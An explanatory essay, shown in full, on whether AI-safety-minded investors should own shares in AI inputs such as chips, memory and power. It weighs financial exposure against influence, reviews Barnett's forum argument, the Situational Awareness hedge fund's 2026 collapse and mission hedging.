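# Whether AI safety investors should buy into chips and the other inputs to AI

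## What goes into building AI, and the argument for owning it

Some people who want advanced AI to be safe argue that they should invest in the companies that sell the chips, chipmaking machines, memory, electric power and data centres used to build it. A safety-minded investor is any person, fund or foundation that invests partly to reduce the risks of advanced AI. If AI grows fast, these companies' shares should rise, and the investor will have more to spend on safety when the need is greatest. Owning shares also gives the investor some say in what a company does. The usual reply is that any stake such an investor could afford is too small to matter.

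The case for investing and the reply to it both depend on what companies need to build AI and which of those inputs are hard to get.

### The inputs

In economics, a production function gives an industry's output for every combination of inputs. For AI, the inputs are whatever goes into building and running it, and the output is capability. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists data, algorithms and compute as the three technical inputs. Compute means the processing that AI chips do, and the chips and data centres that provide it. Skilled people produce all three inputs and run the training. *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (Kasy, 2026) gives a similar list and adds energy.

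Some of these inputs are easier to own than others. Anyone who gets hold of an algorithm or a trained model can copy it at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects, so their owners can keep others from using them and inspectors can count them. Only a handful of firms can make them. Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments that want influence over AI should focus on compute. Investors have the same reason to focus on it, and it is also easier to invest in, since many hardware firms are publicly traded and nobody can buy shares in algorithms as such.

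For language models, researchers have estimated part of the AI production function. Training makes a model better at predicting the next word of a text, and a number called the loss measures how far off its predictions are, so lower is better. Kasy takes up a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind fitted in 2022:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and a model with more of them takes more compute to train. D is the amount of training text. A and B are constants, and E is a floor that no model can get below, because language is partly unpredictable. Doubling N cuts the A term by about 21%, and doubling D cuts the B term by about 18%. Each further doubling takes the same fraction off a smaller remainder, so returns diminish. Changing N doesn't affect the B term, so a company with unlimited chips and a fixed stock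 of text would get close to E + B/D^0.28 but no lower.

### One chip, from lithography machine to power supply

Nvidia designs the AI chips it sells but owns no chip factory. Its engineers depend on specialised design software. Three firms, Cadence, Synopsys and Arm, have more than 60% of the market for that software, according to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*. The report's market-share figures are mostly from 2024 and 2025.

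Printing the finest circuits requires a lithography machine that uses extreme ultraviolet light. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only firm that sells one. The other two big lithography firms, Nikon and Canon, have not brought such a machine to market.

ASML's customers include foundries, companies that manufacture chips designed by others. The largest is TSMC in Taiwan. It had a record 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung was second with 5.9%, according to ANI's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These figures cover all types of chips. TSMC's position is even stronger in AI chips, as its management said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators use its technology.

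The processor then needs memory that can feed it data fast enough. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, and South Korea's SK Hynix had more than half of that market in 2025, according to the OECD. Its rivals are Samsung and Micron.

Packaging joins processor and memory into one unit. Specialists such as ASE and Amkor lead in packaging ordinary chips, while TSMC, Samsung and Intel increasingly do advanced packaging themselves. The OECD found little public information on market shares at this step. The research firm Counterpoint said advanced packaging was still in short supply in the second quarter of 2026, according to *純晶圓代工 台積電連連稱霸！連續兩季拿下73%市占率* (2026), a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

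Nvidia sells the finished chip under its own name. *How Nvidia became the first $5 trillion company, in 4 charts* (De Acosta and Liu, February 2026) puts Nvidia's share of data-centre chip revenue at 81%, citing the research firm IDC. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn mount the chips in servers, and Nvidia also sells complete racks with its own software to run them.

The servers go into data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had over 60% of the world cloud market in 2025, though that market includes all rented computing, not only AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and Meta about a tenth. Smaller companies such as CoreWeave rent out only AI computing.

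The last input is electricity, where no firm has a position like ASML's. A data centre buys from the generators and grids that can reach its site. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have taken stakes in energy suppliers or signed long-term contracts with them. Some of these contracts will bring closed nuclear plants back into service.

So the supply chain starts with a single seller and ends with many. This matters to investors because a company gains most from scarcity when its customers have no other supplier.

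### Bottlenecks, and who gets paid for them

A bottleneck is the input that limits output at a given time, so that more of the others adds little. The extreme case is a production function with fixed proportions:

Y = min(x₁/a₁, x₂/a₂)

Output, Y, equals the smaller of x₁/a₁ and x₂/a₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of two inputs and a₁ and a₂ are the amounts of each needed to make one unit of output.

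Suppose, with invented numbers, that a working chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, and that a data centre has 100,000 chips and a grid connection of 120,000 kilowatts, or 120 megawatts. The number of chips it can run is Y = min(100,000/1, 120,000/1.5) = 80,000, so 20,000 chips sit idle. If the owner doubles the number of chips, Y = min(200,000/1, 120,000/1.5), which is still 80,000.

Now suppose each working chip brings in $20,000 a year. One more megawatt would switch on about 667 chips and bring in $13.3 million a year. At an ordinary price of $80 per megawatt-hour, a megawatt running all year costs about $0.7 million. Because the owner has already paid for the chips, they would still gain from buying the power at any price below about nineteen times the ordinary one. A power company that knows this can charge far more than its costs, unless a competitor offers the same megawatt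 for less.

With 200,000 chips, the advantage lasts only until the grid connection reaches 300 megawatts. Beyond that, extra power is worth nothing to this data centre, and the chip seller has the stronger bargaining position.

Fixed proportions are an extreme because companies can often make do with more of one input when they run short of another. Economists usually model this with the CES function (the letters stand for constant elasticity of substitution):

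Y = (w·x₁^ρ + (1 − w)·x₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Here w is a weight between 0 and 1, and σ measures how easily one input replaces the other. As σ falls towards zero, the function approaches fixed proportions, with each input measured in multiples of the amount needed for one unit of output. As σ grows without limit, the inputs become interchangeable. If x₁ = x₂ = 1 and the weights are equal, then Y = 1. Doubling x₁ alone leaves output at 1 under fixed proportions, but raises it to 1.33 if σ = 0.5, to 1.46 if σ = 2, and to 1.5 if the inputs are interchangeable. When σ is below 1, increasing x₁ alone can raise output only up to a limit. With σ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1, output stays below 2 however large x₁ gets.

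Nobody has a single value of σ for AI, and it surely depends on how long companies have to adjust. Today, more chips can't make up for a lack of power, because a chip without power does nothing. Over several years, companies can substitute more. Google and Amazon design their own chips partly to get more computing from each kilowatt, and better algorithms get the same capability from less compute. The OECD mentions reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, built an effective model with far less compute than others had used. Someone who buys shares in the supplier of a bottleneck is betting that such substitutes will come slowly.

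Chip supply now appears to be the bottleneck. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, an essay on the company's investment plans, quotes its chief executive, C.C. Wei, telling investors in early 2026 that cloud companies had secured their power years ahead and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". Customers who want TSMC to build more factories have an incentive to tell him that, but other evidence also suggests chips are scarce. One Taiwanese analyst, in the report by 聯合新聞網, expects TSMC to be running at full capacity by the end of 2026, and Counterpoint expects foundry prices to keep rising in the second half of the year. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30% that year. This is weaker evidence for a chip shortage in particular, since an hour of computing requires power as well as a chip.

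Kasy thinks data is the most fundamental limit, because developers have already used most of the text there is. Chips can be scarce too, since his concern is how good a model can become through training, and the cloud companies are also short of chips to run existing models for their customers.

The shortage at TSMC arose because demand for AI chips took off while the company's capital spending was roughly flat. Stratechery shows that this spending jumped in 2021 and then barely changed, with small declines in 2023 and 2024. TSMC planned to spend $52–56 billion in 2026, but a new factory takes two to three years to build, so Wei expected this to add almost no supply that year and only a little in 2027. Shortages of this kind can therefore last for years, which benefits anyone who already owns the scarce input. Someone who buys the shares after Wei's announcement gets a worse deal, because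 the price by then reflects what other investors expect from the shortage.

Investors can also easily pick the wrong company. TSMC is the physical bottleneck, yet Nvidia, which buys from TSMC, has a gross margin (the share of sales left after the direct cost of its products) of over 70%. How the two firms split the gains from scarcity depends on their bargaining, so investors can't work it out from the AI production function alone.

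### Two claims, and two ways of being too small

The argument for ownership contains two claims that should be considered separately. The first is about financial exposure, which is how much an investor gains or loses when AI companies and their suppliers do well or badly. Barnett's proposal to buy chip and power shares for profit falls under this claim. The second is about influence, which is the ability to change what a company would otherwise build, sell or refuse to sell.

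The objection also has two versions. The first is that a small investor's purchases may not move the share price, which would leave the company's cost of capital unchanged. (The cost of capital is the return investors demand for funding a company, and a lower one makes it cheaper for the company to expand.) The second is that the investor may have too few votes to change a decision.

Both versions of the objection apply to influence but not to financial exposure, which works the same way at any size. If a share doubles, $1,000 becomes $2,000 and $1 billion becomes $2 billion. An investor can therefore accept all the critics' points about size and still have a reason to buy. That reason still needs defending, because exposure can bring losses as easily as gains, and profits help safety only if someone spends them well.

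Kasy makes the boldest version of the influence claim: "Who controls these inputs controls AI." He starts from the fact that an AI system maximises some measurable objective, which somebody has to choose. In practice, he argues, the people who control the data, compute, expertise and energy needed for training make that choice, so conflicts over AI are fundamentally conflicts between people over who gets to choose.

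This argument has some merit. When TSMC held back on new factories, it limited every company that wanted more chips, and Stratechery calls TSMC a brake on the whole build-out. But while TSMC affected how much AI its customers could build and run, it did not decide what the models were for.

Epoch AI's account of who uses compute shows more clearly the gap between owning compute and controlling the models trained on it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading frontier labs (companies that train the most capable AI models), mostly rent their compute. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre and part of another from a direct competitor, xAI, for up to $15 billion a year. xAI controls that input, but Anthropic still trains the models. The owner of a data centre could refuse to rent it out or set conditions, which would be real power, but doing so would mean giving up a very large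 rent. Kasy's example of an owner's values entering a model is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which he describes as under Elon Musk's control. Musk has that control through the lab, and he doesn't need to own the company that makes its chips.

Even where Kasy's claim holds, it is about control, which a minority shareholder does not have. Whoever holds most of the votes can choose the board, which appoints the managers. A minority owner gets a share of the profit but can be outvoted. ASML has used both arrangements with its suppliers. It bought the maker of its light sources outright, but took only 24.9% of the Carl Zeiss subsidiary that makes its optics.

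Besides the expense, competition law can be an obstacle to control. *On Labs and Fabs* (Aguirre, 2024) mapped the ties among 25 leading companies in the AI supply chain and found that AI labs and cloud companies mostly work through partnerships and seldom through takeovers. The most prominent failed takeover is Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm. The US Federal Trade Commission sued to block it, arguing chiefly that Nvidia could then shut competitors out of Arm's chip designs, and the companies dropped the deal. A safety-minded owner who wanted a chip company to stop supplying reckless labs would be asking for something similar, and a competition authority might disregard the better motive.

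Kasy wants the people whom AI systems affect to have a say over the systems' objectives, for example through assemblies chosen by lot. He argues that market mechanisms cannot deliver this, and he does not recommend buying shares. His thesis gives a reason to care who controls the inputs, but much less reason to think that buying shares is the way to get a say.

### What a share buys

A share is a claim on part of a company's profit, and it usually carries a vote. Nvidia set a dividend of $0.25 a share for 23 December 2026, or $6.04 billion in total, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA's $6 Billion Dividend* (2026). Its shares traded at $136.81 at one point on 4 December, as reported in *英伟达股价跌幅超过9%* (2026), a notice from the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻. At that price, $1 million buys about 7,300 shares, which would earn about $1,800 from the December dividend and carry about 7,300 of roughly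 24 billion votes. Nearly all the gain or loss on such a holding comes from changes in the share price.

None of that $1 million would reach Nvidia, because ordinary share purchases take place on the secondary market, where investors trade existing shares with one another. A company receives investors' money only as primary capital, when it issues new shares or debt. Amazon's additional $4 billion investment in Anthropic in November 2024 was primary capital, and Anthropic named Amazon's cloud business its primary training partner at the same time. Investors who supply money a company needs can bargain for something in return, unlike those who buy existing shares.

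The biggest suppliers are not short of cash. In October 2026 Nvidia announced the largest buyback in history, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026). A buyback is the reverse of raising capital, because the company spends its own money on its own shares. TSMC had sales of about $40 billion in the second quarter of 2026. A new investor with $10 billion could in principle cover nearly a fifth of the spending TSMC planned at the start of that year, but TSMC has no obvious reason to want the money. Epoch AI expected the industry's capital spending on AI to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, so $10 billion would pay for about 1% of a year's spending.

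### The size of a stake

Bloomberg reported that Nvidia's market value was close to $6 trillion on 6 October 2026. On 4 December, 每日经济新闻 reported that it was $3.30 trillion, so an investor who bought at the October level had lost more than two fifths of the money within two months. The shares had fallen 9.14% that day at the time of the report, which took about $330 billion off the company's value, 33 times the largest stake in the table below.

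These companies' values change so quickly that any percentage is soon out of date. The rows below Nvidia's therefore use round figures, which readers can compare with the current value of TSMC, ASML, SK Hynix or a data-centre company such as CoreWeave.

| Value of the company | $1 million buys | $100 million buys | $10 billion buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, about $6 trillion (6 October 2026) | 0.00002% | 0.002% | 0.17% |
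| Nvidia, $3.30 trillion (4 December 2026) | 0.00003% | 0.003% | 0.30% |
| $1 trillion | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% |
| $100 billion | 0.001% | 0.1% | 10% |
| $10 billion | 0.01% | 1% | 100% |

Even $10 billion buys less than a third of one per cent of Nvidia at the lower of its two values. An investor with that much could buy 5% of a company worth up to $200 billion. With $100 million the limit is $2 billion, and with $1 million it is $20 million, the size of a start-up.

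## Buying chip and power shares for profit: a forum proposal and the Situational Awareness fund

An investor with $1 million in Nvidia shares has too few votes to influence the company, but still gains or loses money as the share price moves. Barnett (2020) makes the case for buying on financial grounds alone in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a running thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. The forum is a website for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, and many of them worry about AI. On 12 October 2023, Barnett wrote there that he found it slightly strange that they weren't putting more emphasis on semiconductor shares, given their beliefs about AI.

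### Barnett's argument

Barnett starts from economic models in which AI that can replace human labour makes the world economy grow by at least 30% a year, and perhaps by 300% or 3,000%. In these models, chips do work that produces income, and the income buys more chips. Today this loop stalls because factories can't produce more workers. World output has been growing by about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years. At 30% a year, it would double in less than three.

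Growth at that pace has to end somewhere, so he checks how far away the physical limits are. He calculates that, at 5.6 megajoules of energy per dollar of output, a year of the sun's energy would support an economy of $6.8 × 10^25, more than 100 billion times the present one. That figure seems too low. The sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, which would support about $2 × 10^27 of output a year, some thirty times his figure. This strengthens his point, since it puts the limit even further away.

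He thinks companies that make computer hardware will probably gain a great deal if AI drives this growth, and that "very little of this seems priced in right now". He admits that he made no rigorous calculation for this and that nobody knows who will end up with most of the profit. He still considers chip companies safer than almost any others, especially those that design and manufacture graphics processors, because they are hard for competitors to displace.

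Erich Grunewald replied that he mostly agreed and had bought some semiconductor shares himself the previous winter. But he was concerned that owning such shares might affect the judgement of people who work on AI policy.

### What chip shares returned

MSCI (2026), a firm that compiles share indexes, puts the return on the world's chip shares at 64.0% a year over the three years to 29 May 2026. Its broad index of world shares returned 22.3% a year. At those rates, $10,000 would have grown to about $44,100 in chip shares and $18,300 in the broad index. The three years begin four and a half months before Barnett's comment, so the figures fit his case only roughly.

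Late May was also close to the top. The VanEck Semiconductor ETF, a large US fund that tracks 25 chip companies, peaked on 22 June. On 27 October it was up 54.9% for the year and 16.6% below that peak, according to Total Real Returns (2026), a site that calculates fund returns with dividends included. This implies a gain of about 86% at the peak. By 30 November the gain for the year had fallen to 24.6%, according to VanEck (2026). Replacing the index's 2026 return with the fund's reduces the $44,100 to roughly $36,000, still about twice what the world index had reached in May.

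Individual companies' shares varied much more. Nvidia closed at about $47 on the day of Barnett's comment, adjusted for the ten-for-one share split of 2024. In early October 2026 a share cost about $250, more than five times as much. After the fall to early December, the price was still 2.9 times its level on the day of the comment. TSMC's US-listed shares more than tripled between the comment and the end of 2025, while ASML's less than doubled despite the company's monopoly.

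Anyone who held on had to sit through very large falls, and July 2026 was among the worst months. SK Hynix and CoreWeave at times traded 50% below their peaks, according to The Daily Upside's *Citadel’s Flagship Fund Delivers Standout Gains After Buying Situational’s Distressed Book* (2026). On 30 July, The Business Times' *Citadel buys most of hedge fund Situational Awareness’ stock holdings* (2026) reported that hedge funds, private funds that can borrow heavily and bet against shares, were heading for their biggest monthly loss on record. Prices then jumped, and within five trading days CoreWeave had gained 47% and SanDisk, a maker of flash memory, 33%.

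Earlier falls were deeper and lasted longer. World chip shares lost 47.5% between December 2021 and October 2022 (MSCI, 2025), so Barnett was writing a year after a low. American chip shares lost 71% between January 2001 and November 2008 (MSCI, 2025). MyPlanIQ's *VanEck Semiconductor ETF* (2026) covers the VanEck fund's record back to May 2000 and gives its worst three-year stretch as a loss of 33% a year, which leaves an investor with 30 cents of each dollar. The internet was transforming the economy in those years, but people who foresaw this in 2000 and bought chip shares still lost most of their money.

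### What the gain is evidence of

The rise in chip shares after 2023 was probably not just luck. If investors had priced the shares fairly, at an expected return of 12% a year with annual volatility of 35%, the chance of a 4.4-fold rise within three years would have been between 1% and 2%. This estimate uses the standard model of share prices, which treats each period's percentage change as a random draw. Real markets produce extreme outcomes more often than this model predicts, and people remember the forum comments that came true. Even so, the rise is good evidence that investors in 2023 expected too little profit from chips.

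Chipmakers' gains are much weaker evidence for Barnett's reason. He expected them to gain because AI would replace labour and growth would explode, but growth has been nowhere near 30%. They gained because cloud companies and labs spent far more on data centres than investors had foreseen, and that spending would have raised the shares whether or not AI ever replaces labour. Both explanations predict the gains equally well, so the gains don't favour either one.

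Risk also explains part of the gain. MSCI (2026) reports figures for a version of the world chip index that screens out some companies and caps the largest holdings. Over the three years to 31 July 2026, its volatility was 39%, against 13% for world shares. The Sharpe ratio, which divides the return above the safe interest rate by the volatility, was 1.08 for the chip index and 0.99 for world shares. So an investor with no view on chips who had borrowed to hold three times as much of the world index would have run the same risk and earned nearly as much, before any borrowing cost above the safe rate. Over ten years the gap in Sharpe ratios was wider, with 0.98 for chips and 0.68 for world shares.

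The step that Barnett left uncalculated is harder than it looks, because fast growth changes what investors demand as well as what companies earn. A standard formula values a share from its dividend next year (D), the yearly growth of that dividend (g) and the return investors require (r):

P = D/(r − g)

With D = $1, r = 7% and g = 3%, the share is worth $25. Suppose AI raises g to 30% for companies in general. Investors will then demand a return above 7%, because they can profit from the boom elsewhere and because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. If r rises to 34%, the share is still worth $25. If r rises to 40%, it is worth $10. The owner does well in later years, as do the owners of almost any other asset.

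Chip shares were underpriced in 2023 for the reason Barnett gives only if chipmakers were about to take a growing share of the world's income. That could happen, because wages are more than half of all income, and if chips do the work, that money has to go to someone else. It could go to the chipmakers, to the companies that run the chips, or to customers through lower prices, and Barnett's growth figures don't show which.

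### Which suppliers keep the profit

Nvidia, which designs the chips, did best in the early years of the boom. It had a gross margin of over 70%, while its suppliers TSMC and SK Hynix each turned about half of their 2025 sales into operating profit. Operating profit also deducts research and overheads, so the gap between Nvidia and its suppliers is smaller than the difference between these figures. CoreWeave made a net loss that year, and OpenAI and Anthropic were also losing money.

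Memory shares rose more than shares in other AI inputs during 2026. By late that summer, the memory maker SanDisk had gained more than 490% since the start of the year, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMD, BE, CRWV In Focus* (2026). Bloom Energy, whose fuel cells generate power next to data centres, had gained nearly 180%, the chip designer AMD about 130%, and CoreWeave 14%.

Profits from a shortage fall much faster than sales when supply catches up. A hypothetical memory maker that sells 100 units at $12 each in a shortage, with costs of $6 a unit, makes a profit of $600. Because prices are high, it and its competitors build factories. When these open, it sells 120 units, but the price is $7. Its sales have fallen by 30%, from $1,200 to $840, and its profit has fallen by 80%, to $120. If the price drops below $6, the company loses money on every unit, but it will often keep producing because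 it has already paid for the factory. SK Hynix went through such a slump in 2023, when it made an operating loss of about 7.7 trillion won after memory makers had built too much during the pandemic. Two years later, it made a record profit.

Share prices suggest that many investors expect it to happen again. At the end of July 2026, the companies in MSCI's capped chip index cost 41 times their past year's profit but only 16.4 times the profit analysts expected for the coming year, so analysts expected profits to reach about two and a half times the past year's level. World shares cost 17.0 times expected profit. Investors were therefore paying slightly less for a dollar of expected profit from a chip company than from an average one, which makes little sense unless many of them doubted that the profits would arrive or last.

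AI could also undo the advantage Barnett relies on. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who has made the best-known bet on AI hardware, warned his investors in November 2026 that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could end Nvidia's and AMD's lead over competitors, according to HeadTopics' *KI-Hedgefonds von Aschenbrenner verliert stark, bleibt aber profitabel* (2026). Competitors could also use such a system to do the work of chip engineers.

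### Situational Awareness LP

Aschenbrenner worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the company fired him in April 2024. A few weeks later he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that predicted rapid progress towards AI as capable as people. His hedge fund shares the essay's name and its thesis that AI will need enormous quantities of chips, power and data centres in the next few years. The German article *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026) reports that he started the fund in 2024 with about $225 million and a partner, Carl Shulman. Its backers include Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe; the Meta executives Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman; and the trading firm Jane Street.

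The fund returned 193% after fees in 2025 and 439% in the first half of 2026, which together turn $100 into nearly $1,600. It then lost 67% in July. It lost 65% over the third quarter as a whole, which left it up 88.5% for the year to the end of September, according to a letter to investors reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026). These figures fit the first-half return, since $100 that grows to $539 and then loses 65% becomes about $189.

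Investors' results depended on when they joined. An investment made at the start of 2025 was worth about five and a half times as much by the end of September 2026, while one made at the end of June 2026 had lost 65% of its value. Returns alone would have turned the original $225 million into about $3.6 billion by June, but the fund had more than $20 billion by then, so most of it must have belonged to people who joined after the launch. They had smaller gains to lose, so the headline returns overstate what investors as a group earned.

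Press reports also give the fund's peak size as $45 billion. That figure includes borrowed money and private investments.

Borrowing turned a bad month into a near-collapse. The fund held about four dollars of shares for each dollar of its own capital, so a 17% fall in the shares would wipe out about 68% of its capital, and a fall of about 25% would wipe out all of it. The fund had also sold short the shares of software companies such as Adobe, borrowing the shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. In June and July, software shares rose while hardware shares fell, so the fund lost money on both bets, according to Asianet Newsable's *SNDK, MU, BE, NBIS Stocks Slip*.

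On 29 July a larger hedge fund, Citadel, offered to take over the shares. In less than a day it bought most of a $16 billion portfolio at a discount of about 10%. Barchart's *Billionaire Ken Griffin Just Saved Situational Awareness* (2026) reports that two other possible buyers, Millennium Management and Jane Street, had looked at the portfolio and declined to buy it. The shares Citadel bought rose by 20% or more on the day of the sale. Situational Awareness kept about $10 billion, including a stake in Anthropic worth about $5 billion, repaid its loans and closed its short positions.

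In his November letter, Aschenbrenner blames the way he built the fund and stands by his view of AI. His explanation is partly convincing, because an investor who had owned the same shares without borrowing could have held them until August. But the fund had stopped borrowing by September, and the shares it bought next also did badly.

Those purchases appear in its latest quarterly filing, dated 16 November, which shows its holdings on 30 September. The table compares them with the main holdings at the end of June. The September figures come from Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* (2026) and the June figures from Asianet Newsable. A call option gives the right to buy a share at a set price until a set date, so it gains value when the share rises.

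| Input | Main holdings, 30 June 2026 | Holdings, 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | SanDisk, $5.7 billion; Micron, $5.6 billion | Call options on SanDisk ($183 million) and on a memory fund ($140 million) |
| Data centres | Nebius, $1.2 billion | SharonAI, $441 million; CleanSpark, $39 million; IREN, $22 million; Bitdeer, $20 million; call options on Nebius ($333 million) |
| Power | Bloom Energy, $1.9 billion | Fermi, $11 million; call options on Bloom Energy ($389 million) |

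TSMC was also among the five largest holdings before the crash. The two memory makers accounted for more than half of the $20.24 billion in the June filing, so the fund had bet most of its public portfolio on one shortage. In September, more than 80% of the value of its shares, excluding options, was in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out AI computing. SharonAI fell 58% in October and another 11% in the first half of November, according to NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (2026). If the fund kept its shares, its $441 million stake fell to about $165 million, even without any borrowing.

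The filing doesn't show whether the fund did hold on. Managers with more than $100 million in US-listed shares must file the form, called a 13F, within 45 days of the end of each quarter. They list the shares and options they have bought, but not short positions, loans, cash, private stakes or most shares that trade only abroad. They report options at the value of the underlying shares, so the $389 million beside Bloom Energy is not what the fund paid or could lose. The form also omits the price at which the options can be exercised and the date they expire.

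The filing of 14 August shows how misleading this can be. It showed $20.24 billion of shares, but not the loans that had paid for many of them or the fund's bets against software companies. The fund had also sold most of the portfolio two weeks earlier, which someone copying its holdings from the form could not have known.

There is little evidence that the fund has changed how anyone builds AI. Coverage of its trades, lenders and returns in The Business Times, Barchart and Business Standard mentions no board seat, shareholder proposal or safety condition attached to an investment. The fund bought its public holdings from other investors, though its private stakes may have given companies new capital.

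It did affect share prices. When Citadel removed the threat of a forced sale, AI shares rallied. But the companies that pay for most data centres took little notice. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft reaffirmed their spending plans just after some of their suppliers' shares had halved, as The Daily Upside reports. (Whether buying shares speeds up AI at all is a separate question. Barnett thought that it might, a little, and that a large payout could make up for it.)

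### Objections and replies

Economists who believe that markets are efficient would say Barnett's argument defeats itself, because if a few lines on a public forum can explain why chip shares should rise, professional investors can work it out too, and the price already includes it. The returns since 2023 count against a strict version of this view, but they also make it harder to repeat Barnett's claim, plausible in 2023, that few investors had thought about AI replacing labour. By November 2026 the VanEck fund alone held $60 billion, and well-known investors were betting against chip shares. Michael Burry, for example, had options that would pay out if that fund or Nvidia fell, according to Asianet Newsable's *Situational Awareness Revives AI Portfolio After Summer Collapse*.

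Anyone who says today that little is priced in therefore needs to do the calculation that Barnett skipped. Aschenbrenner has at least done part of it. In his November letter, he says that the leading labs could together reach more than $1 trillion in annual revenue by the end of 2027, and that the market prices in only a fraction of the progress he expects. Readers can check the revenue forecast in a little over a year, but even if it comes true, it won't show how much of the money goes to the chipmakers.

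Another worry is that governments will take the profits. Barnett answers that a state that nationalised chip production would not necessarily take everything investors had earned before then, and that very high taxes are more likely than an end to private property. He is right that an investment can still be profitable under heavy taxation. If $1,000 of shares rises tenfold and the state takes 80% of the gain, the owner still has $2,800. A tax on all capital would apply to the alternatives too, so only measures aimed at AI companies count against chip shares in particular.

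But such measures are most likely in the scenario that is supposed to make the shares valuable. If chips did most of the world's work, their owners would have extraordinary power, and governments would have strong reasons to step in. The political risk therefore grows with the potential gain, so investors can't account for it by subtracting a fixed amount from their estimate. Prices already react to much milder threats. NDTV Profit reports that investors in the autumn of 2026 worried that Democratic wins in the US midterm elections would hinder data-centre construction.

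A further objection concerns the community of donors more than any single investor. Many people who give to AI safety already have their wealth in AI companies, and charities that depend on them would suffer if all of it fell at once. Barnett accepted in 2023 that effective altruists should avoid putting too much into one asset, but asked how much they actually had in semiconductor shares. It was a fair question, though the answer depends on what else donors own. Consider one whose money is all in a frontier lab, with annual volatility of 40%, and who moves half of it into chip shares that are just as volatile. With a correlation of ρ between the two, the volatility of the whole is

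40% × √((1 + ρ)/2)

If a donor splits a portfolio equally between two assets that each have 40% volatility, and their correlation is 0.8, the portfolio's volatility is 38%, so the split gives almost no protection. With a correlation of 0.1, it falls to 30%. Situational Awareness ended July with about half of its remaining money in Anthropic and then bought data-centre shares. A manager who wants as much exposure to AI as possible may do that on purpose, but it would be a poor way to spread risk for a charity with salaries to pay. The opposing argument, known as mission hedging, is that donors should want money to arrive when AI moves fastest, even if they have less when it slows down.

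Grunewald objected that people who own chip shares may think less critically about the semiconductor industry and may be slower to support policies that reduce its revenue. He limited this objection to people who work on AI governance, especially compute governance, which means controlling AI through the supply of chips. These people might have to recommend a cap on chip sales or a pause in data centre construction. If such a policy would cut share prices by 20%, an analyst with $100,000 in chip shares would stand to lose $20,000 by recommending it.

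Grunewald gave no example of anyone whose views had shifted, so the bias is a plausible guess, but the conflict of interest behind it is real. NDTV Profit attributes the autumn fall in AI shares partly to fear of a slowdown in AI development, fuelled by comments in September from Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who run Anthropic and OpenAI. Many safety-minded investors hope for a slowdown, yet those who owned AI shares lost money when one began to look more likely. The conflict doesn't depend on the size of the stake relative to the company, because a holding too small to matter to Nvidia can be most of its owner's savings.

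Barnett does not answer this in the comment. Holding the shares in a donor-advised fund, an account whose money can go only to charity, partly addresses the conflict because the owner has no personal gain to protect. But someone who hopes to give away $10 million still has a reason to prefer policies that protect the shares' value. Selling the shares before taking a job in AI policy removes the conflict, but it also removes the financial exposure.

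## Semiconductor shares as a hedge against fast AI progress

Barnett wants donors to buy chip shares because he expects them to beat the market. Mission hedging is a reason to buy them even if a donor doesn't expect that. It means holding assets that rise in value when the problem one wants to solve gets worse. When AI advances faster than expected, researchers have less time to make it safe, so a donor who worries about AI may want shares that rise at the same time.

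### Roth Tran's foundation

The idea comes from research on charitable endowments. *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (Roth Tran, 2017) asks how much a foundation should invest in a company whose business it opposes. Most foundations either refuse to own such companies or ignore the conflict and invest for the best return. Roth Tran argues that some foundations should own more of these companies than an ordinary investor would.

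*Mission insurance* (2019), an article from the American Economic Association, gives the example of a foundation that fights smoking and owns tobacco shares. If the tobacco companies persuade lawmakers to relax advertising rules, their shares rise, and the foundation can spend the gain on fighting back. The foundation loses money if the companies go out of business, but it then no longer needs that money to fight smoking.

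In Roth Tran's model, a foundation divides its endowment among several assets. A shock then changes both the returns on those assets and the amount of harm in the world, and the foundation spends everything it has on reducing the harm. Moving a little money from asset k to asset j changes the foundation's expected utility, per dollar of endowment, by

Cov(U_A, r_j − r_k) + E[U_A] × E[r_j − r_k]

Here r_j and r_k are the two returns, U_A is the good that one more dollar does, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high at the same time. The first term favours the asset that pays more when money does more good. The second favours the asset with the higher expected return, which every investor cares about. If both assets have the same expected return, the second term is zero, but the foundation should still move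 money into the one that pays more when the harm is worst. A hedge can therefore be worth holding even if its expected return is no higher than the market's.

The hedge only works if a donated dollar does more good when there is more harm. Roth Tran gives two reasons why it might. Damage can grow faster than the activity that causes it, as when developers destroy the last of a species' habitat. A charity's work can also remove a fixed fraction of the harm. For the same cost, a campaign that persuades 1% of smokers to quit helps 100,000 people in a country with 10 million smokers and 200,000 in a country with 20 million.

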